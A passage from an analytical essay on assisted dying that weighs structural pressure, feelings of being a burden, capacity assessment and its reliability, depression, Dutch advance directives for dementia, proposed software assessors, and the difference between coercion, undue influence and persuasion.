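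### When the state withholds support and offers death

Structural pressure differs from coercion because no identifiable person applies it. Braun (2026) argues that this distinction does not always hold, because a state can put coercive pressure on disabled people to die if it unjustly withholds support from them while making assisted dying available.

She relies on baseline theories of coercion, which separate threats from offers. Under these theories, a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave a person below a certain baseline. A robber's victim who refuses to hand over his wallet gets shot, which leaves him far worse off than before. A customer who refuses to buy a coat is no worse off than before, so the shopkeeper has only made her an offer.

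The difficulty is choosing the baseline. In *Coercion* (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a slave whose owner beats him every day. The owner proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with what normally happens, since refusing only brings the usual beating, but it is a threat compared with what the slave is owed, which is not to be beaten at all.

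An invented case shows how the choice of baseline affects assisted dying. Nadia has a painful, incurable condition that qualifies her for Track 2. Living in an accessible flat with proper care would be worth 8 to her. Her present life, on the third floor of a building without a lift, is worth 3, and death is worth 4. The measure of coercion is:

shortfall = baseline − value of declining

If the baseline is her present life, the shortfall from declining is 3 − 3 = 0, and the state has merely made her an offer. If the baseline is the support that the state owes her as a matter of justice, the shortfall is 8 − 3 = 5, which is so large that, on Braun's view, her request isn't voluntary enough.

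It matters that the same party causes the injustice and makes the proposal. A driver who demands a high price to give a stranded hiker a lift is taking advantage of him. If the driver had stolen the hiker's car that morning, he would also have caused the hiker's predicament. On Braun's account, the state is like the driver who stole the car, but only where the injustice is continuing and the state could remedy it.

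There are reasons to doubt the comparison. The slave owner will continue the beatings unless the slave agrees, but nobody has told Nadia that she must stay on the third floor unless she dies. The state is also much less of a single agent than the driver. In Canada, the federal parliament writes the criminal law on assisted dying, while provinces and cities provide most housing and home care. Braun answers that the state is a collective agent, and it does seem odd to let a government escape responsibility because two of its departments don't coordinate. But one can hold the state responsible for Nadia's housing without thinking that it is coercing her to die.

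The more serious difficulty is that refusing Nadia's request gets her nothing. When a court cancels a contract that someone signed at gunpoint, the victim gets back what the robber took. Nadia still lives on the third floor, a life she values at 3, and has lost a death she valued at 4. Kayla Wiebe and Amy Mullin argue in *Choosing death in unjust conditions* (2023) that people in her position can still choose autonomously, and that refusing them would add to the harm. The state would be using its own failure to house her as a reason to make her endure that failure.

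Abernethy adds that restricting assisted dying can amount to using people as a means to an end. A campaigner might hope that Nadia's continued suffering will shame the government into building accessible flats, but Nadia hasn't agreed to suffer for the campaign.

Braun could reply that a government barred from approving Nadia's request has more reason to house her. In *Hard Choices*, Kious takes a middle position. He compares assisted dying with other hard choices, in which people accept something normally bad for them because of their circumstances. In his view, injustice invalidates such a choice only when someone can reasonably remedy the injustice in a way that improves the person's life. On this account, Nadia's case depends on how soon the city can house her. If it can do so next month, it should house her before anyone helps her to die, but if she would have to wait eight years, it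 helps her little that a better government could have housed her sooner.

### What "a burden" can mean

Many people who choose assisted dying say they feel like a burden, and opponents often cite this as evidence of pressure. The Oregon Health Authority reports that about 42 per cent of the people who died under the act in 2024 had expressed concern about being a burden on family, friends or caregivers. Health Canada's figures for 2023 are similar, at about 45 per cent for Track 1 and 49 per cent for Track 2.

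Patients' reasons for seeking assisted death differ from those in the classic arguments for legalization. *Rethinking assisted dying* (2025) notes that the Philosophers' Brief, which eminent philosophers submitted to the US Supreme Court before its 1997 rulings, centres on a terminally ill patient in agony. Patients in Oregon, however, cite loss of autonomy and of enjoyable activities more often than pain.

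A recorded concern shows that the patient had the thought and that the doctor knew of it, but not how much it mattered. In Oregon, the doctor completes the form after the death and can mark several concerns, so the same mark may represent the main reason or a passing remark. The mark could also be the same for a mother whose son complains about the cost of her care and for one who has always hated being looked after, but whose son begs her to stay alive. The first may be coerced, while the second has an ordinary preference about how to live.

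The figures also need a comparison group. McPherson, Wilson and Murray reviewed earlier studies in *Feeling like a burden to others* (2007) and found that 19 to 65 per cent of terminally ill patients reported the feeling. Oregon's 42 per cent is well inside that range. Dying people commonly feel like a burden, and most never ask for help to die, so the feeling alone can't be driving most requests.

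A patient's sense of being a burden is still worth asking about, because it can change. In *“Assisted dying” and the psychiatric reality of death*, Wilson Jones (2026) draws on three decades of psychiatric work with seriously ill patients and writes that an overwhelming sense of being a burden can change dramatically even when the illness doesn't. Extra help at home might relieve a woman who worries about exhausting her daughter, but it would do less for someone who finds all dependence humiliating.

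The two Canadian tracks differ much more on loneliness. About 47 per cent of Track 2 recipients in 2023 cited isolation or loneliness, compared with about 21 per cent under Track 1. Illness can cause loneliness by making it hard to leave the house. But other people can often relieve loneliness, which makes this figure more troubling than the one for feeling like a burden.

### Are poor and disabled people over-represented?

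If structural pressure caused many requests, poor and disabled people would probably use assisted dying more than others do. Colburn describes three systematic reviews that found no such pattern. Rietjens and colleagues (2012) found that assisted dying was strongly linked only with higher education. Steck and colleagues (2013) found no correlation with disability or with vulnerability in general. Emanuel and colleagues (2016) covered Belgium, Canada, Colombia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and five American states, and found no jurisdiction in which vulnerable patients had assisted deaths at higher rates than the general population. Two later Canadian studies found that people of low socio-economic status were no more likely to use assisted dying.

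These results point the same way as the Oregon and Dutch findings that Petersen and Dige cite. But they say little about Track 2, which began in 2021, after the people in these studies had died. National totals can also hide a problem in a small group. Suppose that 20 per cent of Track 1 recipients are poor, the same as in the population, but that 40 per cent of Track 2 recipients are. Since Track 2 accounts for 4.4 per cent of Canada's assisted deaths, the overall share would be:

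0.956 × 20 + 0.044 × 40 ≈ 20.9 per cent

Poor people would be twice as common as expected in Track 2, and the national figure would rise by less than one percentage point.

Both sides can also explain away results they don't like. Where a group does use assisted dying more, Colburn attributes this to greater need and individual choice rather than greater risk. Opponents can say that poor people would use it more if they had better access to doctors. Either explanation may be correct, but someone who accepts whichever one suits them won't learn much from the numbers. Interviews with applicants, and with eligible people who didn't apply, could help decide between them.

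For disability, the answer depends heavily on the definition. The groups challenging Track 2 say that every qualifying condition is a disability, so all recipients are disabled and there is nothing to compare. Abernethy notes that most recipients don't describe themselves as disabled. An opponent writing in PoliticsHome reports that one in ten applicants in New Zealand is disabled, and complains that little else is known about them. One in ten is not high for a group of mostly old and dying people, so that count must also use a narrow definition.

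### How doctors judge disabled lives

Disability Rights UK says that doctors have pressed disabled people to accept "do not resuscitate" orders because of judgments about their quality of life, and that this was not confined to the pandemic. In *Physicians' Perceptions Of People With Disability And Their Health Care* (2021), Iezzoni and colleagues reported that about 82 per cent of the 714 American doctors they surveyed thought that people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people. But 54 per cent of the people with serious disabilities whom Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed for *The disability paradox* (1999) rated their own quality of life as good or excellent.

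The survey didn't ask about assisted dying, so it can't show that these doctors would approve requests too readily. But a doctor who would want to die in the applicant's place may find her request so natural that he never asks about her housing. The same low opinion could also lead him to refuse her request, because if he thinks of disabled people as helpless and easily led, he may doubt a decision he would accept from anyone else. An assessor who knew more about living with the condition might be less likely to make either mistake.

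People who have recently become disabled can underestimate their own future lives too. Abernethy discusses a Canadian study of people with spinal cord injuries, half of whom reported suicidal thoughts in the first two years. Looking back after they had adjusted to living in the community, none wanted an assisted death. He also mentions a man with a sudden neurological illness who is now grateful to the doctors who refused him an assisted death under Track 2.

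Abernethy answers that few Track 2 recipients are in this position. In 2023, more than half had lived with their condition for over five years, and fewer than 5 per cent for under a year. The spinal injury study gives good reason for caution with newly disabled applicants, but hardly any reason to turn away someone who has had ten years to adapt. Because it surveyed survivors, it also could not include anyone who had died by suicide. Even so, 5 per cent of several hundred people is more than a handful, and duration is a poor guide to the situation of people who have been ill for years without ever receiving decent care.

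Opponents similarly expect that some people who now choose to die would, if their request were refused, try an unpleasant therapy and recover a life worth living. Abernethy doubts we can assume this. An applicant must already have tried every available option she considers acceptable, so the untried ones are those she has decided against, and she may go on refusing them.

### What a pressure check leaves out

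An assessor checking for pressure usually looks for a person applying it. Nadia would pass that check, since nobody wants her dead. The opponent in PoliticsHome complained that the English and Welsh bill would legally require everyone not to care why someone wished to die, even if that person had no other options.

The UK Government's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill 2026* is an official assessment of how the bill might affect equality between different groups. The health and justice departments published it on 28 August 2026, two weeks before the Commons rejected the bill. The Christian Institute, which opposes assisted dying, quotes the assessment's main passages in its article *Marginal groups more likely to be coerced into assisted suicide*. Officials wrote that disabled people "may feel subtle pressure" because of attitudes or a lack of suitable services. They named neglect,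 poverty and difficult living conditions as structural pressures, and added that pressure "is not necessarily felt or applied by other people". They also noted that disabled people are twice as likely as others to suffer domestic abuse, and warned that people from ethnic minorities might disproportionately choose an assisted death to escape hardship or abuse.

Schadenberg (2026), in *British Government Admits Disabled People May Face Assisted Suicide Pressure*, treated the document as an admission. In one respect it was, because campaigners had said that the assessment of an earlier bill ignored these dangers. The UK DDPO Monitoring Coalition (2025), which represents deaf and disabled people's organisations, complained that the earlier assessment took the safeguards at face value. In Merron (2026), a health minister responds by letter to a peer's similar complaint that it concentrated on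 access to an assisted death rather than safeguarding.

But the passages from August 2026 describe what could happen. The officials reasoned from known disadvantages, such as higher rates of abuse, to a possible effect on requests. Colburn cites reviews that looked for that effect in places with assisted dying and didn't find it. The assessment is therefore better support for asking applicants about structural pressure than for predicting that many will die because of it.

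In its advice on the earlier bill, Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission recommended that assessors consider whether social attitudes or a lack of services were pressuring someone to end their life early. An assessor could ask what would have to change for the applicant to want to live, and whether anyone has tried to change it. Nadia might answer "a flat with a lift". It is harder to say what the assessor should do then, because a doctor can't provide the flat.

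### Support before approval

Canadian law already provides a partial remedy. Track 2 assessors must tell applicants about counselling, disability support, community services and palliative care, and offer them consultations with providers. They must also agree that the applicant has seriously considered these options. These rules do not require anyone to supply the services, so Nadia can meet the requirement to consider a flat without ever being offered one.

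Some people would delay legalization until care improves. Zubir Ahmed, a surgeon and Labour MP, made this argument before the vote in September 2026, saying that access to palliative and social care too often depends on where a person lives. The EHRC, which takes no position on assisted dying in principle, made a more limited request in evidence published by UK Parliament. It called for an assessment of health and social care, particularly palliative care, before any law took effect. Colburn opposes waiting for justice first because people who want to die go on suffering in the meantime. No country has ended discrimination against disabled people, so a strict version of this condition would amount to a permanent ban.

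A guarantee for each applicant would be more precise. Braun wants states that allow assisted dying to urgently ensure that disabled people have adequate resources, and wants assessors to consider unjust conditions when they judge a request. One could combine these proposals into a rule that nobody may approve a request while the applicant lacks support she is owed and would accept.

Suppose 100 people who are not dying apply while lacking such support, and 40 of them would withdraw if they received it. Suppose also that the state provides it to 70 per cent of those 40 and 70 per cent of the other 60. Of the 40, 28 get support and choose to live, and 12 get no support. Of the other 60, 42 get support and still want to die, and 18 get no support. The table compares three rules.

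| Rule | Choose to live, with support | Die | Still waiting, without support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve at once | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Wait until support arrives | 28 | 42 | 30 |
| Wait until support arrives or a deadline passes | 28 | 72 | 0 |

Both waiting rules save the 28 people who choose to live once they get support. The rules differ in what happens to the 30 people whom the state fails to support. Without a deadline, 18 people who would want to die however well the state treated them can't do so, and everyone would count these as blocked exits. The other 12 are also blocked exits if Wiebe and Mullin are right that such requests can be free, though Braun would say their requests weren't voluntary enough to grant. With a deadline, those 12 die because they lack a flat or a carer. The deadline also weakens the pressure on the state to provide support, because the state no longer has to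 house someone who dies after the deadline passes.

Providing support to more applicants would help under either waiting rule. If the state provided it to 95 per cent of applicants, the choice of rule would matter for only the remaining 5 people. A legal right to support, which a court could order a city to provide, would probably help Nadia more than asking her doctor to judge whether injustice had made her request involuntary. It would be expensive, and other disabled people might reasonably object if asking to die became the quickest way to get a flat. The state could avoid that incentive only by giving the same right to people who had never asked to die.

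Dying applicants would need a different guarantee. Someone with three weeks to live can't wait for a housing department, so her guarantee would have to cover help that can arrive within days, such as pain relief, a night nurse or a hospice bed. Her application would have to go ahead while she waited.

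## Assessing the capacity to decide

Whatever support an applicant has received, someone must judge whether she can decide. Capacity concerns a particular decision, so a man who can no longer manage his savings may still be able to choose where he lives. Doctors have long judged whether patients can consent to treatment or refuse it, and exit procedures are mostly based on their methods. Those methods were not designed for people who ask to die, which is why psychiatrists disagree about how well they work.

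### The four abilities

Legal standards vary, but most require four abilities. *Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) discusses a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot whose surgeon recommends amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses, saying she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body intact. Her own doctor has noticed her becoming more confused over the past year, and she now seems depressed to him.

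She must be able to express a choice and keep to it. If her illness made her reverse it every few hours, nobody would have a decision to act on. She must understand the relevant facts, which a doctor can check by asking her to explain in her own words what is wrong with her foot and what will probably happen without the operation. She must also appreciate that the facts apply to her. She would fail this requirement if she could recite that gangrene kills but insisted that her own foot was healthy. And she must be able to reason, which means comparing the options and giving reasons for preferring one.

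Appelbaum concludes that she is competent to refuse if she can do all this, even though refusing may kill her. The assessor judges how she reached her decision, not whether it was a good one. Her depression and confusion are reasons to consider a psychiatrist's opinion, but they don't determine whether she is competent.

Appelbaum would require a relatively high level of performance from the patient because her life is at stake. Courts also seem to demand more ability as the consequences become more serious, though some writers object to this sliding scale. Every applicant for assisted dying would be near the top of the scale, so it makes the test stricter for all of them but doesn't help an assessor distinguish between them.

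### The test in English law

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 contains a similar test. A person lacks capacity if she cannot understand the information relevant to the decision, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate her decision. The inability must also result from an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain. The Act doesn't list appreciation, but assessors usually consider it under "use or weigh".

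Assessors must presume that a person has capacity unless the evidence shows that she probably lacks it. They must take all practicable steps to help her decide before concluding that she can't. They must not treat her as incapable merely because her decision is unwise.

The bill that the House of Commons debated in 2025 adopted this test. In *The Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill for England and Wales* (2025), the Royal College of Psychiatrists objected that the Act gives assessors no framework for a decision to end one's own life. Gareth Owen, a psychiatrist who has studied capacity for over 20 years, told MPs that neither clinicians nor the courts had experience of applying the test to that decision, according to Hansard (2025). Laura Hoyano, a law professor who gave evidence beside him, pointed out that doctors already assess patients who want a ventilator switched off, knowing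 that they will die.

Owen thinks refusing treatment and requesting assisted dying are different kinds of decision. A patient who refuses treatment is using a right to keep others from interfering with her body, whereas an applicant for assisted dying wants others to help end her life. That is a good reason to give doctors different duties, but it is less clear why the patient would need different mental abilities. In both cases she has to understand that she will die and compare that with living on.

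The presumption of capacity is a more practical problem. Annabel Price, who represented the College, asked whether it should apply to this decision when she appeared before the Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). Lord Markham, a member of the committee, replied that some psychiatrists consider the Act adequate. He added that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, feared a second test would cause confusion.

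Whitty had also told MPs that most people either clearly have capacity or clearly lack it. The presumption therefore matters mainly for the people in between. Suppose assessors are unsure about 10 of every 100 applicants, and 3 of those 10 lack capacity. If assessors resolve doubt in favour of capacity, 3 people die who were unable to make the decision, but if they resolve it the other way, they block 7 people who were able to.

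Parliament also left open what an applicant needs to understand. The Law Society's *Terminally Ill Adults (End of Life) Bill* (2025) supported an amendment listing the relevant information, including the care available, the likely course of death with and without assistance, and the right to change one's mind at any stage. Without such a list, one assessor might fail an applicant for knowing too little about hospices while another might never mention them. The Law Society also noted that a doctor who works hard to fulfil the duty to help people decide could end up pressuring an applicant to choose death.

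### How an interview runs

The assessor first makes sure that the patient has received the relevant information, often by having a doctor repeat it in front of both of them. He then asks her to put it in her own words, say what she believes is wrong with her and what she expects to happen, and explain how she made her decision. If she struggles, he looks for treatable causes, such as fever, sedation or lack of oxygen. A trusted friend in the room may help if she is too anxious to concentrate, though the friend could also be the person pressuring her. Appelbaum advises assessors to see a patient at least twice before finding that she lacks capacity.

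The most widely used structured assessment of capacity is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment (MacCAT-T). The interviewer fills in the details of the patient's illness and options, asks set questions, and scores each of the four abilities. This takes about 20 minutes. The test has no pass mark, so the interviewer must combine the scores with everything else they know about the patient.

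The tool's format depends heavily on verbal recall, which puts people with dementia at a disadvantage, according to *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies*. A review of *Assisted dying requests from people in detention* criticises the tool for measuring mainly intellectual abilities and leaving out the part emotion plays in decisions. This is a serious gap when the question is whether despair has distorted someone's judgment.

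### How well assessors agree

Researchers usually measure agreement with kappa, which is 1 when assessors always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than they would by chance. In *Consistency of Physician Judgments of Capacity to Consent in Mild Alzheimer's Disease* (Marson 1997), five experienced physicians watched videotaped interviews with 29 patients. The interviews followed a standard format, but the physicians had no legal criteria for judging the answers. Their kappa was 0.14, which could easily have been chance. They agreed on 98 per cent of their judgments about healthy older people, so they disagreed almost entirely about patients whose capacity was in question.

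Marson (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, repeated the exercise with specific legal standards and 21 patients. Kappa for the physicians' overall judgments rose to 0.48. Some of the improvement may be due to the patients, about half of whom had moderate dementia and were probably easier to judge. The physicians agreed most often about whether a patient had expressed a choice (84 per cent) and least often about whether the patient appreciated its consequences (67 per cent).

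Structured interviews have produced better agreement between assessors. Raymont, Buchanan and colleagues (2007), in *The inter-rater reliability of mental capacity assessments*, gave experts transcripts of such interviews with 40 medical inpatients and found a mean kappa of 0.76. In London, two interviewers saw the same 55 psychiatric inpatients on different days, using the MacCAT-T and an ordinary clinical interview, and reached a kappa of 0.82.

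Those patients were deciding about treatment, which psychiatrists discuss with patients every day. Agreement was lower (kappa between 0.40 and 0.45) when five experienced psychiatrists watched 555 interviews in which people with Alzheimer's disease decided whether to take part in research. This was partly because some psychiatrists were stricter than others and partly because they rarely assessed such decisions. Assisted dying would be at least as unfamiliar to most assessors in a country that had just legalized it.

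Assessors can also agree about a patient's answers and still disagree about her capacity. In *The Greek version of the MacArthur competence assessment tool for treatment*, three psychiatrists gave 39 inpatients almost identical scores, but scores don't determine the threshold for capacity. When the London researchers and a panel of experts discussed the cases they had disagreed on, they found that some had accepted a single stretch of sensible reasoning as enough, while others had judged that any serious inconsistency meant a patient lacked capacity. They also suspected that they had been more willing to find capacity in patients who agreed to treatment.

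With assisted dying, assessors disagree about which answer is sensible. Ganzini, Leong and colleagues (2000) surveyed American forensic psychiatrists for *Evaluation of Competence to Consent to Assisted Suicide* and found that those with ethical objections to the practice wanted a higher threshold for competence. An applicant's result could therefore depend on who assesses her, and high agreement (kappa) among like-minded assessors would not reveal this.

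Doctors on an ordinary ward may miss incapacity that a specialist would find. *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment in patients* (Fassassi, Bianchi and colleagues, 2009) compared clinicians' judgements with a senior psychiatrist's on a Swiss medical ward. Excluding patients who were unconscious or severely impaired, the psychiatrist judged that 14 of 157 lacked capacity. The experienced clinicians' reported accuracy means that they identified 8 of those 14 and wrongly doubted the capacity of 5 of the other 143. If the psychiatrist was right, the clinicians missed 6 patients even though they were assessing capacity for the study.

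### Depression among people who ask to die

Ganzini, Goy and Dobscha (2008) studied 58 people in Oregon who had asked a doctor for help to die or had contacted an organisation that supports assisted dying. Their paper, *Prevalence of depression and anxiety in patients requesting physicians' aid in dying*, reports that 15 met the criteria for depression. Eighteen of the 58 received a prescription, including 3 of the depressed patients, and all 3 died by using it within two months of the research interview. They were a third of the 9 people in the study who died this way, though with numbers this small the proportion could easily have been quite different.

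Price told MPs that about 20 per cent of people near the end of life have diagnosable depression, so the Oregon figure of 26 per cent is not much higher. Van der Lee and colleagues (2005) found a clearer link in *Euthanasia and Depression*, a Dutch study of 138 cancer patients who had about three months to live. Those with a depressed mood were about four times as likely to request euthanasia.

Doctors seem to turn away some depressed applicants, while other depressed applicants withdraw. *Prevalence of depression in granted and refused requests for euthanasia and assisted suicide* (Levene and Parker, 2011) reviews the evidence. In the best studies from Oregon and the Netherlands, 8 to 47 per cent of people who requested an assisted death had depressive symptoms, compared with 2 to 17 per cent of those who received one.

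Oregon's law requires a doctor who suspects that a psychiatric disorder is impairing a patient's judgment to refer her to a specialist. Price said that this now happens in around 3 per cent of completed cases. That seems low compared with the share of applicants who have depression, but doctors may have recognised the depression and judged that the patient still had capacity. A referral might not resolve the doubt. When Ganzini and colleagues surveyed Oregon's psychiatrists in the 1990s, only 6 per cent were very confident that they could tell in a single meeting whether a psychiatric disorder was impairing the judgment of someone who wanted to die.

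### Why depression does not remove capacity by itself

Most people with depression perform adequately on capacity tests. The review *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* describes an early study in which 70 of 92 patients in hospital with major depression had no impairment in any measured ability. Appelbaum notes that milder depression, treated outside hospital, may not impair capacity at all. *Mental capacity in psychiatric patients*, a review of 37 papers, found that most psychiatric inpatients, not only those with depression, could make decisions about their treatment.

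Depression can still undermine a particular decision. Half of the 22 impaired patients had trouble with appreciation, the ability to apply the facts to oneself. Owen (2013) found that among psychiatric patients who understood the facts well, this ability mattered most to judgments of capacity. Suppose Ruth is depressed and dying of lung disease. If she says that nothing could ever ease her breathlessness, although treatment eased it last week, hopelessness may be preventing her from appreciating her situation. But she may be able to decide, even if she is just as sad, if she says that treatment would help but she doesn't want another month of needing it.

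Treating the depression can help show which kind of case it is. Price told peers that a wish to hasten death often diminishes when doctors treat the depression. Ganzini and colleagues found in the 1990s that recovery from depression left most older patients' views about life-sustaining treatment unchanged, but that the most hopeless patients often came to want more of it. But depression can take weeks to respond to treatment, so someone with ten days to live may die before doctors learn whether it has worked.

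### Can a wish to die be evidence of incapacity?

Doctors who work to prevent suicide treat a wish to die as a warning sign, and in most settings they are right to. But the wish cannot serve as proof of incapacity in assisted dying, because every applicant has it and so every applicant would fail. Treating depression as proof of incapacity is only slightly less sweeping. In the survey of forensic psychiatrists, 58 per cent thought that major depression should automatically make a patient incompetent to choose assisted suicide, a rule that would exclude someone like Ruth whatever she said.

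An assessor who ignores a patient's wish to die and checks only her grasp of the facts could miss that illness is shaping the wish. The Royal College of Psychiatrists gives the example of anorexia, in which a patient may prefer death to gaining weight. She may be able to explain precisely what starvation does to her body. But her preference is often a symptom that fades with treatment, and starvation can impair her memory and her ability to weigh information.

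Assessors can treat a wish to die as a reason to investigate capacity rather than as proof that the person has or lacks it. They can ask when the wish began, whether it fits the values the person held before becoming ill, and whether it depends on a false belief. These questions are less informative for someone who has been ill since she was 14, because she may have no earlier adult values to compare. They could also lead assessors to distrust people whose values change after a diagnosis, although this happens to many mentally healthy people.

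The Netherlands has the longest experience with such cases because its law does not exclude psychiatric suffering. Its review committees counted 219 assisted deaths on psychiatric grounds in 2024, about 2 per cent of all assisted deaths. Most people who apply on these grounds do not receive one. The Expertisecentrum Euthanasie, a specialist clinic that many of them approach, granted about one in ten of their requests between 2012 and 2018. Doctors there do not treat a competent request as sufficient, since they must also find that the suffering has no prospect of improvement.

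It is harder to establish how well Dutch doctors assess capacity. Doernberg, Peteet and Kim (2016) examined published reports on 66 psychiatric cases for *Capacity Evaluations of Psychiatric Patients Requesting Assisted Death in the Netherlands*. Of the reports, 36 gave only an overall verdict on capacity, and just 5 mentioned all four abilities. In 8 cases the doctors disagreed about capacity, and the assisted death still went ahead. The reports are written by the review committees, so the doctors may have done more than the summaries show. But without a fuller record, neither critics nor defenders can check whether the doctors were right. Price recommended recording assessments in England and Wales, with the patient's consent, including assessments that patients fail. She said researchers currently cannot see why anyone failed.

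### An earlier self and a present one

Some people write in advance, while they still have capacity, that they want to die once dementia has reached a certain stage, by which time no assessor could find them capable. Dutch law allows such a directive to take the place of a spoken request.

The leading case concerns a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease who died in a Dutch nursing home in 2016. In her first directive, from 2012, she asked for euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband. In a 2015 revision, she asked for it when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she often said she wanted to die, but at other times said it was too soon. Her doctor concluded that she could no longer understand the question and that she was suffering unbearably. On the day of the euthanasia, the doctor sedated her without telling her and did not ask whether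 she wanted to die. The woman moved as if to get up, and relatives held her while the doctor continued.

A review committee found that the doctor had breached the due care criteria, and prosecutors charged her. A court in The Hague cleared her in 2019, and the Supreme Court upheld that result in April 2020. It held that a doctor may follow a written directive when a patient with advanced dementia can no longer express their wishes, provided the directive covers that situation and the doctor meets the other criteria. If the wording is unclear, the doctor may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient intended. The doctor need not confirm the request with a patient who can no longer form a wish about it, but must consider whether the patient's words or behaviour show that the directive no longer fits the patient's situation.

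One objection is that the directive did not cover the situation, because the woman asked to die when she herself thought the time was right. That seems to reserve the decision for later, and she never made it. The court answered that a doctor may read the two versions of the directive together and need not take each phrase literally. This prevents poor drafting from defeating a clear intention, but it also lets the doctor choose the interpretation that leads to the patient's death.

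Other critics object to the secrecy. In 2017 more than 200 Dutch doctors signed a newspaper advertisement refusing to end the life of a person with advanced dementia who could not confirm the request. Defenders reply that telling the patient would have frightened her without helping her understand. They add that her movement may have been a reflex rather than a refusal, though nobody could ask her which it was.

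Philosophers disagreed about such cases long before this one. Ronald Dworkin argued in *Life's Dominion* (1993) that a competent person's view of how her whole life should go takes precedence over what she enjoys or wants once she can no longer hold such a view. Rebecca Dresser replied that the patient as she is now has interests of her own, and that an earlier self who misjudged what dementia would be like should not be able to sacrifice them. Agnieszka Jaworska added that many people with dementia can still value things after they can no longer plan for them.

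Dworkin's argument is strongest when the patient is plainly suffering, because her earlier and present interests then agree, while Dresser's is strongest when she is content. A rule could reflect this by requiring full capacity to make a directive but much less to stop one, so that any apparent refusal halts the procedure. This would protect a patient who has come to like her life, but it would also block the procedure for a patient who flinched without meaning to refuse.

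### Software as the assessor

Philip Nitschke, who founded the right-to-die organisation Exit International, wants software to replace psychiatrists in assessing the mental capacity of people who wish to use the Sarco, a device for assisted suicide. In 2021 he told the broadcaster Swissinfo that he aimed to develop an artificial intelligence system to do this. When the device was first used, in Switzerland in 2024, the organisers relied on a conventional psychiatric assessment instead. Exit International does not appear to have published any study comparing the software's results with clinicians' assessments. With validated instruments such as the MacCAT-T, a person makes the final judgment.

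Such software could apply the same threshold to everyone, whereas two psychiatrists may apply different ones. It could also reduce delays. An applicant who cannot find an assessor has no exit, even if she has the capacity to decide. The Royal College of Psychiatrists estimates that England is short of almost 700 consultants, and 58 per cent of the psychiatrists who answered its survey would not take part in assisted dying.

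But it would be hard to show that the software worked. Appelbaum points out that there is no clear standard for checking a clinician's verdict, and the same is true of a program's. Developers could train a system to match psychiatrists, but it would then learn their biases, and good examples would be scarce because very few psychiatrists have assessed many requests to die. On the Swiss ward, a short capacity questionnaire identified only about 5 of the 14 patients whom the psychiatrist judged incapable, fewer than the clinicians did. A modern language model might do much better because, unlike a questionnaire, it can ask follow-up questions. Someone would have to test it on patients whose capacity is in doubt, because almost any method does well on easy cases.

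People could also practise. If a program wrongly passed one in ten people who lacked capacity, someone without capacity who could retake the test freely would have about a 41 per cent chance of passing within five attempts, assuming the attempts were independent. It would be less risky to have software check a recorded interview and flag any of the four abilities the assessor forgot to ask about.

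### A clear-headed decision under threat

Pressure can weaken capacity itself. Owen told MPs that a mild impairment, too slight for a diagnosis, can combine with an intense family relationship to leave a person unable to weigh the decision, even if her relatives mean no harm. He said that the courts struggle with such cases and that researchers have not yet turned what they know into training for ordinary assessors.

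The woman with cancer, whose son has threatened to stop looking after her, has no such impairment. She can state her choice, explain her illness and accept that it is killing her. Because the threat is real, she can also reason soundly that without her son nobody would feed or wash her, and that she would rather die than live like that. She would pass the MacCAT-T, and a second assessor would probably agree with the first. She would also have capacity under the 2005 Act, since being afraid of her son is not an impairment of her mind or brain. In England, the High Court can use a power separate from the Act to protect adults who have capacity but are being coerced, but only if somebody has discovered the threat.

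## Detecting coercion and manipulation

An assessor could test this woman's reasoning without learning about her son's threat. To discover it, he has to ask about the people around her. He also has to decide which kinds of influence matter, because most people discuss a request to die with somebody, and most of those conversations are harmless or helpful.

### Coercion, undue influence, manipulation and persuasion

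Coercion means getting someone to choose something by threatening to leave them worse off than they have a right to be. A son coerces his mother when he says he will stop washing and feeding her unless she applies to die. He may be free to stop caring for her eventually, but not without arranging other help.

Undue influence means using someone's trust or dependence to replace their judgment with your own, and it can happen without any threat. For example, a daughter who manages her father's money, medicines and visitors might tell him every evening that it is time to die, until he agrees because he is too tired to argue. English courts developed the idea for contracts and wills, and in *Re T* (1992) the Court of Appeal applied it to a medical decision. A pregnant woman had refused a blood transfusion after spending time alone with her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The court allowed doctors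 to give her one, partly because of the mother's influence. Lord Donaldson, one of the judges, advised doctors to consider how tired, ill or drugged a patient is, and how close she is to the person persuading her. Many applicants for assisted dying are exhausted and depend on the people closest to them.

Manipulation distorts what a person believes or feels. A nephew manipulates his uncle by hiding a letter offering a hospice bed, so that the uncle asks to die because he expects to suffer at home. Ordinary persuasion gives people reasons they can examine and reject. A friend who has watched a painful death might honestly explain to a patient why she would choose an assisted one, and then accept the patient's answer.

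Braun, Henking and colleagues (2026), in *Freiwilligkeit bei Anfragen nach Suizidassistenz*, divide the possible pressures differently, into threats, offers, emotional leverage and persuasion. Relatives use emotional leverage when they say they will be angry or disappointed if the patient decides to go on living. Even persuasion can put pressure on a patient, for example when a doctor mentions that many people in the same position consider assisted suicide a good option. The paper adds that people can apply any of these pressures without meaning to, so an assessor who looks only for bad intentions will miss some of them.

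In one of the paper's examples, a niece says she can no longer pay for her aunt's care. This isn't strictly a threat unless the aunt has a moral right to the money, but it could affect the aunt's decision as much as a threat would. If an assessor asked the aunt whether anyone had threatened her, she could truthfully say no.

*Persuasion or coercion?*, a study of community mental health care, identifies more practical signs of coercive influence: using a lever, making clinical decisions conditional on what the patient does, and leaving the patient no free choice. The son uses his mother's care as a lever by making it conditional on her applying. The niece attaches no condition, because the money will stop whatever her aunt decides.

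### Where the line is disputed

The bill for England and Wales required that nobody had "coerced or pressured" the applicant, but it did not define pressure. The Law Society wanted Parliament to clarify which behaviour would count as pressure without being coercion. MPs had considered a definition and worried that it would exclude behaviour they hadn't foreseen. The Law Society suggested that there should at least be a code of practice with practical examples. The bill required a code on assessing capacity but none on assessing voluntariness.

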